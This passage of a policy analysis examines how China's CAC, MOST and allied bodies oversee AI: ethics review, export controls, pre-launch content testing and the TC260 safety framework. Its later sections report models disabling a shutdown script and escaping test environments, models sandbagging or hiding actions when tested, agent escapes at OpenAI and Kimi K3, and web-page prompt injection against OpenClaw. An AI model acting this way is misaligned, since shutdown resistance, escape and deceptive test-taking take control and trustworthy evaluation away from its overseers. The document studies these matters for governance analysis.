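A project leader must tell the committee where the data come from, how the algorithm works, how the team will test the system and who will use it. The application must also include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee considers whether the project has social value, treats people fairly, protects privacy, is adequately explained and keeps proper records. Its two criteria closest to concerns about losing control of advanced AI are whether the system will be robust in extreme conditions and whether users can intervene in its operation.

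The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must give reasons for a refusal, and the applicant has three working days to appeal to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once a year in most cases and can suspend or end it.

Outside experts must conduct a second review of the same three kinds of AI research that appeared on MOST's 2023 list. The annex translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes them in almost the same words. State-owned companies under the central government apply for this review to the ministry responsible for them, while most private companies apply to their province. The experts must reply within 30 days, and the committee must then follow up at least every six months. An outside service centre may carry out the first or the second review,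 but not both for the same project.

The list doesn't mention training above a certain scale, help with biological or cyber weapons, or systems that might escape human control. A large language model could still qualify because it may be able to mobilise public opinion. An unreleased frontier model would then face government-organised review for a reason unrelated to its most dangerous abilities. Under the 2023 measures, the developer's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, so the government may never hear of a model if the committee thinks the category doesn't apply.

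Article 26 creates another gap by letting a project skip the second review if it already faces registration, filing or approval under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if that procedure checks ethical compliance. This spares companies from proving the same thing twice. But the CAC's filing tests mostly concern prohibited content, so a chatbot developer could avoid an expert panel on research risks by passing a test of its product's output. Whether that happens depends largely on how strictly officials interpret the ethics condition. Geopolitechs' commentary says companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article of the measures requires this.

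The measures divide supervision as follows.

| Task | Responsible body |
|---|---|
| Overall guidance of science ethics supervision | MOST |
| Ethics governance for AI | MIIT, with other departments |
| List of projects that need a second review | MIIT and MOST, with other departments |
| Supervision of individual organisations | The ministry for the field, or the province |
| National registration platform | MOST, under the 2023 measures |
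| Interpretation of the AI measures | MIIT, with other departments |

MOST thus shares control of the list and runs the platform where organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects and file annual reports. If organisations report honestly, the platform gives MOST a rare view of AI research before release, though MOST must share this information with the other departments.

MIIT does most of the remaining work. In May 2026 it launched an ethics review pilot in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Concordia AI reports that two research institutes under MIIT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan to write the supporting standards. The academy is also considering a service centre of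 its own, which would let it sell reviews as well as write the standards for them.

The measures set no penalties of their own and rely on the same four laws as the CAC's generative AI measures. Of these, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology is the most relevant to research that breaks no data or security rule. It lets the authorities order a correction, take back public money, confiscate illegal income and temporarily bar serious offenders from publicly funded research. These penalties would alarm a university laboratory, but a company that trains models with its own money has much less to lose unless it has also broken one of the other laws.

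### The powers that remain

MOST can best influence research through public funding. A university or state laboratory that wants a major grant must meet the commission's priorities, and MOST could add safety conditions, such as requiring laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them. The conditions MacroPolo describes concern strategic priorities and the commission's authority, not safety. Public funding matters less to the companies that train China's largest models, which fund most of that work from revenue and investment. MOST's influence is probably strongest over institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it helped to found in 2018.

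The ministry can also punish research misconduct. Rules it issued with 21 other bodies in 2022 treat obtaining an ethics approval by fraud as misconduct, and offenders can lose grants, awards and the right to apply for new projects. MOST also sent provincial science departments a guide to responsible research, *负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）* (2023), for reference. It covers matters such as choosing a topic, managing data, citing sources and sharing credit. This part of MOST's work protects the honesty of research, but a team could follow the whole guide and still build a dangerous model.

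Once MOST's investigators have a case, they can demand documents, question people, enter a site, copy records, and seal premises or seize equipment for up to 30 days, with one extension of the same length. The ministry's penalty rules apply these powers to violations of laws on scientific progress, biosecurity, technology transfer and a few other subjects, none of them specific to AI. The rules date from just before the reorganisation and still list the regulation on human genetic resources, which the health commission now enforces. MOST could perhaps search an AI laboratory under the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, but it would first need to show that it had jurisdiction, rather than MIIT or a province.

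MOST's clearest connection with frontier models is through export control. China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry leads on the catalogue and, according to its spokesperson, has revised it repeatedly with MOST since 2001. The Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), also a joint document, added battery technologies.

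On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict models with certain world-leading abilities and models with two trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

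The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's explanation of the proposal. In these provisions, Chinese regulators name a dangerous ability and attach a legal consequence to it, which they have not done in the CAC's published AI cases. The threshold of two trillion parameters is also closer to a compute threshold than anything in the CAC's rules, although it measures a model's size rather than the computing power used to train it.

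The controls apply only when technology leaves China, so a company could train a restricted model at home without a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps, websites and APIs, but a company would normally need a licence to install one on a customer's own servers abroad. Open-source releases would get a licence almost automatically, and technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

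MOST's role in running the system is technical. Under rules from 2009, the provincial commerce department reviews the trade side of a licence application and the provincial science department reviews the technology, within 30 working days. For the new AI items, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said both ministries had asked research institutes and industry bodies for detailed assessments and listened to major companies. This work requires people who can tell an important technology from an ordinary one, and gives MOST a reason to follow what leading developers are building.

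The commerce ministry, however, controls the procedure. Under the joint notice of 16 October, comments on the draft were due at its security and control bureau by 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register on the ministry's platform and state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. They must do this when they sell or license the technology, and also when a foreign owner takes control of the Chinese company that holds it. If a developer ignored these rules, the commerce ministry would contact it before MOST did.

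### The gene-edited babies

The best-known test of China's control over dangerous research came in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter human cells. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls faced the risks of an untested procedure for little medical benefit.

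Chinese rules prohibited the experiment. In 2003 MOST and the health ministry had issued guidelines that allowed research on human embryos for only 14 days after fertilisation and forbade researchers to implant them. The health ministry's 2003 standards for fertility treatment banned genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction. Medical research on people also needed approval from an ethics committee. But no criminal law specifically covered implanting edited embryos, and the ethical guidelines carried no serious penalties.

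He got around each safeguard. Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that he had forged an ethics approval, organised his own team and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the volunteers. He recruited eight couples, one of which dropped out. The investigators also found that he had raised the money himself, without official supervision. STAT, an American health news site, reported the following month that project documents named MOST among the possible funders. If the documents were accurate, the ministry may have paid for part of the work without knowing what it was.

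Journalists, not regulators, exposed the experiment. MIT Technology Review broke the story on 25 November 2018 after its reporter found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press, which had already interviewed He, published its account soon after, and he released videos about the twins. He wanted recognition and was about to speak at a scientific summit in Hong Kong, whereas a researcher who preferred secrecy might have gone undetected for years.

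Once the news was out, the National Health Commission quickly told Guangdong to investigate, and within days Xu Nanping, a vice minister at MOST, announced that the ministry had ordered the people involved to stop their research. The province established the facts and the university dismissed He. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Science officials barred all three for life from receiving public research money or approval to use human genetic resources, and health officials barred them for life from working in assisted reproduction.

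MOST's sanctions were severe for an academic, but a court imposed the prison sentence under a law about unlicensed doctors. Health officials, the province, the police and the judges handled most of the case. The case also offers little evidence about how MOST would treat a researcher with strong political support, because this researcher had brought China worldwide criticism and punishing him served the leadership's interests.

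The rules changed a great deal afterwards. The leadership approved the plan for a national ethics committee in July 2019. A 2021 amendment to the criminal law made it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. In February 2023 the health commission, MOST and two other agencies issued new rules on research involving people, which cover universities and research institutes as well as medical institutions. The general ethics measures followed later that year, and the first violation they list is forging approvals. MOST then lost control of human genetic resources, and with it one of the sanctions it had used against He.

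Ethics review still has the main weakness it had in 2018. It begins with an application from the researcher, so a committee can't review a project it has never heard of. The 2023 measures give anyone the right to report a violation, which might have helped in He's case, since several scientists abroad knew of his plans and said nothing publicly. But the measures don't create inspectors to look for unreported research.

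An AI developer that wanted to avoid review would find it much harder to hide the training of a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, than a clinic would to hide work on a few embryos. But the people best placed to notice run data centres, power grids and industrial policy, and they report to companies, provinces, MIIT and the NDRC. MOST would probably learn of the project from them, or from its own platform if the developer chose to register it.

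## Can either body judge whether an advanced model is dangerous?

The CAC can judge fairly well whether a chatbot's answers break China's content rules. But neither the CAC nor MOST has publicly shown that it can measure whether a model could break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Most of the Chinese specialists who work on such tests belong to institutes that can't keep a model off the market.

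### What the pre-launch test measures

The national standard behind the CAC's filing procedure, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups and requires a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering them all (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026, English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

| Group | Kinds of risk | Minimum questions on each | Minimum for the group |
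|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, or promoting terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy or harm to health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
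| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides what the other 870 cover. Three-quarters of the 1,130 concern the first two groups, which deal with political and social content. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second.

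The standard's list of 31 kinds of risk doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control by name, and the standard doesn't require any questions about them. A careful company might include a question about making a nerve agent, which could fit under terrorism, harm to health or "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to.

A model passes if at least 90% of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, up to 100 answers can contain a risk and the model will still pass. Testers score the model's answers before the service's filters remove anything.

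The score gives every failure the same weight. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on terrorism and a model answered all 50 badly and everything else well, it would score 97.5%. That model would pass unless testers also set a pass mark for each kind of risk. A 90% pass mark makes sense for offensive remarks, because filters can catch many of the failures and one that slips through does limited harm, but it would be far too low for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic.

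The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when the model refuses to answer, one of questions it should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank includes questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a model can't meet the standard by declining to discuss politics altogether.

Much of the remaining assessment concerns training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run an automated check on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. A few provisions cover security in the usual sense, such as requiring companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger, and to keep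 the systems that train a model separate from those that serve customers. These provisions protect the model from attackers but don't measure what harm the model could do to others.

Even a question about weapons would only show what the model will say. To find out what a model can do, testers usually give it tools and a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how far it gets. They also try to defeat its safeguards, as a determined user would. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor and one of the standard's drafters, has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular attempts to defeat safeguards. The rules rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly.

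The company, the province and the central CAC all work from this standard. Most of the work is sampling records, reading answers and comparing them with a list, so a provincial office can do it without specialists in advanced AI. About 40 organisations helped write the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud. The CAC gets some of its expertise from the companies it regulates, which probably makes the test more practical but gives those companies a say in how hard the test is. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

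This focus on content was deliberate. When the first national standards on AI security came out in 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted that the final versions, like the drafts a year earlier, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

### The technical bodies

| Body | Whom it serves | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 | The CAC, which guides its AI work; formally, it belongs to the national standards administration | Standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
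| CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre | The CAC | Warnings about network attacks; help with standards |
| CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | MIIT | Regular tests of AI models and products |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Neither regulator directly, though its director chairs TC260's AI safety group | Research on frontier risks and how to evaluate them |
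| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Its member institutions | Meetings, joint statements and contact with foreign experts |

The CAC's own technical strength is in network security. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. In mid-March CNCERT warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that made the program leak data, and that some plug-ins were malicious. It then published separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to *AI Safety in China*. This was a competent and fairly quick response to a new product. It dealt with how outsiders could attack an AI system, which is close to CNCERT's traditional work.

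CAICT, which works for MIIT, does the most regular testing. It launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and invites companies to register their products. Companies that take part receive certificates. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, notes that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. Anonymity may persuade companies to volunteer, but customers can't tell which models did worst.

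A major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, tested code-writing models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as *AI Safety in China* reported. The CAC's pre-launch test might not have revealed this, because its standard doesn't cover hacking.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Asia Society names the laboratory among a handful of Chinese institutions building real skill in evaluation. Another is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi runs under the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

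According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), leading institutions launched CnAISDA around the French AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network, not a government laboratory, and its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several members test models, but the network itself doesn't.

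It has some influence through voluntary promises. In July 2025 CAICT and other members published safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, updating a December 2024 version by adding a promise to guard against frontier risks. CAICT planned to follow up with signatories through disclosure and testing, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

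MOST has good access to scientists, partly through personal links. Xue Lan, who chairs its expert committee, also helped to convene CnAISDA. MOST could therefore find people to advise it on a worrying model, but no testing body comparable to CAICT is known to report to it. Ethics committees wouldn't fill that gap, because they don't test models themselves.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

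TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers many of the dangers missing from the pre-launch test. TC260 has published a new version each September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that the risks included an AI system becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans. The framework didn't rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The English edition, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025), called for government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny, with duties for developers, service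 providers and users.

Version 2.0 dealt with severe risks in more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. TC260 recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. For loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an extreme situation, and it wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages. It also introduced a way of grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 had by then acknowledged two widely discussed routes to an AI catastrophe, weapons and loss of control.

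These proposals still left a regulator with little to measure. Developers could remove documents about pathogens from a model's training data, but only a test would show whether the model could work out the missing steps from ordinary biology. A circuit breaker helps only if someone notices in time that the system is out of control.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes, companies and two bodies linked to the CAC, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version describes some kinds of loss of control as present problems. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop beyond what people can predict and control. It also describes models that ignored an order to shut down and disabled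 the shutdown script, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to get a better score. The second case resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Another behaviour on the list is that some models detect when they are being tested and deliberately perform worse, or hide what they have done, to get a more favourable result. TC260 concludes that this challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A regulator that relies on a fixed bank of questions would struggle to notice it, because a model that hides an ability would look the same as one that lacks it.

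TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports, not to tests by Chinese regulators. The examples show that the CAC's advisers follow the research closely and take it seriously, but they aren't evidence that the CAC could detect the same behaviour in a model from Moonshot or Alibaba.

The framework's long section on cyberattacks also warns that attackers can now direct complex operations in ordinary language, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may start an attack on its own. A separate appendix covers managing agents. TC260 newly calls for shared principles on catastrophic risks, but it still describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

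Four days before version 3.0 appeared, *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had also flagged the risk of losing control of AI and the risks of combining AI with biology. The CAC's concern has support from the top, since Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. But testing a model for these dangers takes much more expertise than warning about them. To act on its warning about biology, the CAC would have to decide which biological tasks matter, find specialists who can judge a model's answers, and set a level of ability at which it would refuse a launch.

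None of the three versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law regards version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, China Daily, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a more political explanation, which is that the CAC didn't rush to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and TC260's yearly updates helped the CAC keep its influence.

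The framework matters most if TC260 turns it into standards that the filing procedure can use. TC260 moved quickly at first, publishing a draft plan of the standards needed four months after version 1.0. By October 2025, some of the planned standards on labelling were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. It has been slower to address severe risks. Its September 2025 guide to AI emergencies classifies incidents and explains how to respond, but Concordia AI found that the guide didn't explicitly address frontier risks.

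### Expertise without authority

Asia Society argues that the Chinese bodies that know the most about testing models lack the power to act on that knowledge, while those with the power lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models. CAICT can find that a model has poor safeguards against hacking but can't stop its release. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but it mainly tests the chatbot's content.

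China's technical institutes also appear to lack the links with cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists that CAISI, the American testing centre, has developed. And they seem to have no channel, through the police for example, for testing models under classified conditions. Both matter because an ordinary AI researcher may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, and the people who can tell may not be free to discuss it. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but its members' testers don't work as closely inside companies as CAISI's do.

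Several developments since early 2026 suggest that the gap is narrowing. On 20 March TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety, which it had previously grouped with quantum computing and other subjects. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group brings much of the expertise that Asia Society found scattered into a committee that writes standards for the CAC. At its first meeting Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

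By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, and more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its second meeting, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260 has also published a 90-page study of AI agents that identifies 11 threats. Most are immediate, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but Concordia AI saw some concern about loss of control in the study's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

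CAICT expanded its benchmark on 10 February 2026. Version 2.0 added a category for frontier safety, which covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. The expansion is the clearest sign that a government institute intends to measure the dangers the CAC's standard leaves out.

The plans are well ahead of the results. TC260's April priorities included agents, safeguards and companion services, but had no separate item on biological misuse or on testing for dangerous abilities. CAICT's programme for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark, and *AI Safety in China* couldn't establish when the frontier tests would begin. CAICT's first results of the year concerned agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many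 failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, so a test limited to what they wrote would have made them look safer than they were.

Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent the most extreme dangers are. In late 2025, before the escapes that TC260 describes, the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. It might rank the danger differently now. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), published in January, says that AI safety has become harder to test and that traditional management methods are poorly suited to it.

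In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. An episode in August 2026 suggests that it still does, at least as far as the public can see. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This evidence that a leading Chinese model could evade controls came from a foreign government's testers, and no Chinese regulator is known to have published a comparable finding. China's security agencies may run such tests in secret, so the lack of published results is weaker evidence about what the state as a whole can do.

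Lack of technical skill can't be the whole explanation. Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors frontier risks without a state laboratory's support. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. If Concordia AI can produce regular assessments, the CAC could presumably get them too, from its own staff or from contractors. The CAC has focused its work on content for a decade, and dangerous abilities have so far been a topic for its advisers.

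The American gap that Asia Society describes extends to the security agencies. They have legal powers and secret knowledge, but Congress and the White House didn't set them up to evaluate AI models. Still, since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, which has no known Chinese equivalent. An executive order of June 2026 also started a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies take part voluntarily, giving the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

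China could close its gap more easily in one respect, because the CAC already has the legal power that CAISI lacks. If TC260 added tests for hacking or biological misuse to the filing requirements and the CAC accepted results from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, the institutes' findings would have legal force. But CAICT belongs to MIIT, so the CAC would have to rely on a rival ministry's institute or build its own laboratory. The tests would also still take place only after the company had trained the model.

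## What do the two bodies gain or lose by enforcing strictly?

The CAC gains from being strict about political content and visible harm to children, but gains little from delaying a leading AI developer. MOST has even less reason to be strict, because its success depends on the research it would restrict. Both bodies answer to leaders who want AI to grow quickly and stay under control, so the rewards for their officials change when those leaders give more weight to one goal or the other.

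### The CAC between control and growth

The main reason for China's early AI rules has been fear that AI would weaken the party's control over public discussion, according to law professor Angela Huyue Zhang in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She gives the example of ByteDance's news app Toutiao, which app stores temporarily removed in April 2018 for spreading inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed algorithms that chose videos by popularity, and the authorities made it add human oversight.

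This history makes some failures much more dangerous for CAC officials than others. If a chatbot insults the party, users can post the answer within minutes, and superiors will ask who approved the chatbot. But it may be years before anyone notices that officials never asked a developer whether its model could help make a biological weapon.

Contacts close to the regulators described the same priorities at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The contacts are unnamed, but their account matches the CAC's pre-launch test, which mostly covers content.

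The party doesn't publish how it assesses the CAC's leaders, and their later careers show only how much their prospects depend on the party. Xu Lin, director from 2016 to 2018, became party secretary of Guizhou province in 2022. His predecessor, Lu Wei, received a 14-year prison sentence in 2019 for taking about 32 million yuan in bribes.

The CAC also has to help the industry grow. With the NDRC, MOST and MIIT, it leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has more than 500 members, including the major technology companies. Zhang describes such associations as brokers between government and business, and notes that officials have sometimes used them to choose which companies receive subsidies. The CAC influences companies through "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights. These let it see how a company works from the inside, but also give it an interest in the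 company's success.

Competition between agencies gives the CAC a reason to write new rules. Zhang calls it an ambitious agency that has moved from online content into share listings, price discrimination and recommendation algorithms. Each new subject makes the CAC more important but also brings it into conflict with ministries that promote the industry. The CAC alone published the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, but MOST, MIIT and the NDRC co-signed the final measures that July. Zhang sees these three as a counterweight to the CAC's preference for strict control.

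The CAC did fairly well in that negotiation for an agency that wants authority. It lost some of its strict wording but kept the filing procedure, which lets it decide which chatbots reach the public.

### A science ministry with little to gain

MOST builds up the field it would have to restrain. In 2023 alone it approved 25 national AI computing platforms, public centres for training models. If it stopped a major project, it might be stopping work it had helped plan or pay for. The party commission it serves also wants breakthroughs, and MOST would have none to report from a cancelled project.

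Zhang sees this conflict across the whole government, which makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Facial recognition firms, for example, trained their systems on government data and then sold them to government customers. Zhang concludes that the state is not strongly committed to strict regulation.

A scandal could still make MOST strict, as the gene-edited babies did in 2018. But MIIT now leads the ethics review of AI, so MOST would get only part of the credit for catching a dangerous project and could pass on much of the blame for missing one. MOST has a stronger incentive to enforce export controls strictly, because a licence requirement for advanced models may help preserve China's lead in a technology. MOST can therefore restrict exports while promoting Chinese science.

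### Hierarchy, volatility and fragility

Zhang explains in her book *High Wire* why Chinese technology regulation swings between neglect and severity. She set out the argument in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*.

Top leaders set policy, regulators carry it out, and companies and the public rank below them. Because regulators answer to the leadership, they do very little when it supports an industry or hasn't made its wishes clear. Once leaders signal alarm, regulators compete to show their loyalty and tend to do too much.

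This leads to volatility. Problems build up during the quiet years, and news of them passes through several layers of officials, who may lose or distort it. Leaders therefore learn of a problem late and react strongly. They are also slow to learn of the damage their reaction causes, so they eventually reverse course just as suddenly.

Zhang calls the result fragility. Regulators may be addressing a real problem, but their methods frighten investors and cause harm they didn't intend. On 24 December 2020 the market regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating the e-commerce company Alibaba. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% on the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion in market value. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the shares rose because investors had feared worse.

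In *HIGH WIRE*, a review of the book, Yeo describes the three features as a loop in which leaders use the loss of market confidence to justify further intervention. About 18 months after the crackdown began in late 2020, the leadership clearly signalled that it was easing. In the 2024 interview, Zhang predicted that AI regulation would stay lax for some time, "until something really bad happened".

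### How well the model fits 2025 and 2026

Several decisions in 2025 fit the lax phase. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included submitting a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan did not. National standards for generative AI also became easier to meet. One covers the examples that people label to train a model. AI Safety in China reports that a draft would have required 30% of these labels to serve security, and that the final version lowered the share to 3%. But it also added a minimum of 200 examples for each of 31 kinds of risk, or 6,200 in total, so companies still have a substantial task.

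An early technical document for another standard referred to frontier risks once, naming deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The committee dropped the reference before it published the draft national standard and never restored it.

The CAC's work on content fits the model less well. In 2025 and 2026 it ran repeated campaigns, made labels compulsory and regulated AI companions, while the legislature raised fines. If regulators held back whenever leaders supported an industry, most of this should not have happened. The model works better if content and development follow separate signals. The leadership has long been strict about online speech and has wanted faster AI development for almost as long. The CAC can obey both by policing chatbots' output and leaving AI training largely alone. But this version of the model no longer predicts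 one cycle for the whole industry.

The sudden swing that Zhang expects has not come. China has had no AI disaster to trigger it, so the most important part of her prediction remains untested in December 2026. The OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 happened abroad, and TC260 responded by adding similar cases to a voluntary framework. The AI export controls proposed in October are a real tightening, but the ministries consulted companies and published a draft first, a much more orderly process than the events of late 2020.

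Yeo also doubts Zhang's prediction that American caution about regulation would discourage China from being strict, because the CAC controls online content so tightly. Given the agency's political power, Yeo questions Zhang's claim that it has less capacity than MIIT or the NDRC. But the CAC can be both powerful and short of capacity, since Party backing can force companies to obey its orders without supplying the engineers needed to decide what those orders should be.

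### From draft to final rule in 2023

Changes between a draft and a final rule are some of the best public evidence of what a regulator wanted and what it gave up. The table compares the April 2023 draft on generative AI, in *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), with the final July text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

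| Subject | April draft | July final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All generative AI products offered to the public | Only services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Softer |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate | "Effective measures" to improve accuracy | Softer |
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to improve them | Softer |
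| Prohibited answers | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal and correction of the model, with a report to the authorities | No deadline, but a new duty to report |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information | Mixed |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors | Softer |
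| Penalties where no statute applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Suspension, with no fines | Softer |
| Inspections | Information on data and algorithms on request | The same kind of information, plus technical and data support for inspectors | Stricter |
| Services from abroad | No specific provision | Blocking of services that break Chinese rules | Stricter |

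The final text also added an explicit exemption for research and internal use, and three articles that encourage innovation, shared computing power and public training data.

*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, lists Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies among those whose comments appear to have influenced the text of the measures. Research institutes linked to MIIT also commented. The influence of these comments is uncertain because the CAC did not publish a list of them with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

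Some of the changes only corrected duties that no developer could meet, such as guaranteeing that every chatbot answer was true or that a vast collection of internet text was accurate. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at Han Kun, say the final measures took account of both industry feedback and technical limits. Even a regulator with no interest in pleasing companies would have had to change those duties, or else either punish every developer or leave the rules unenforced.

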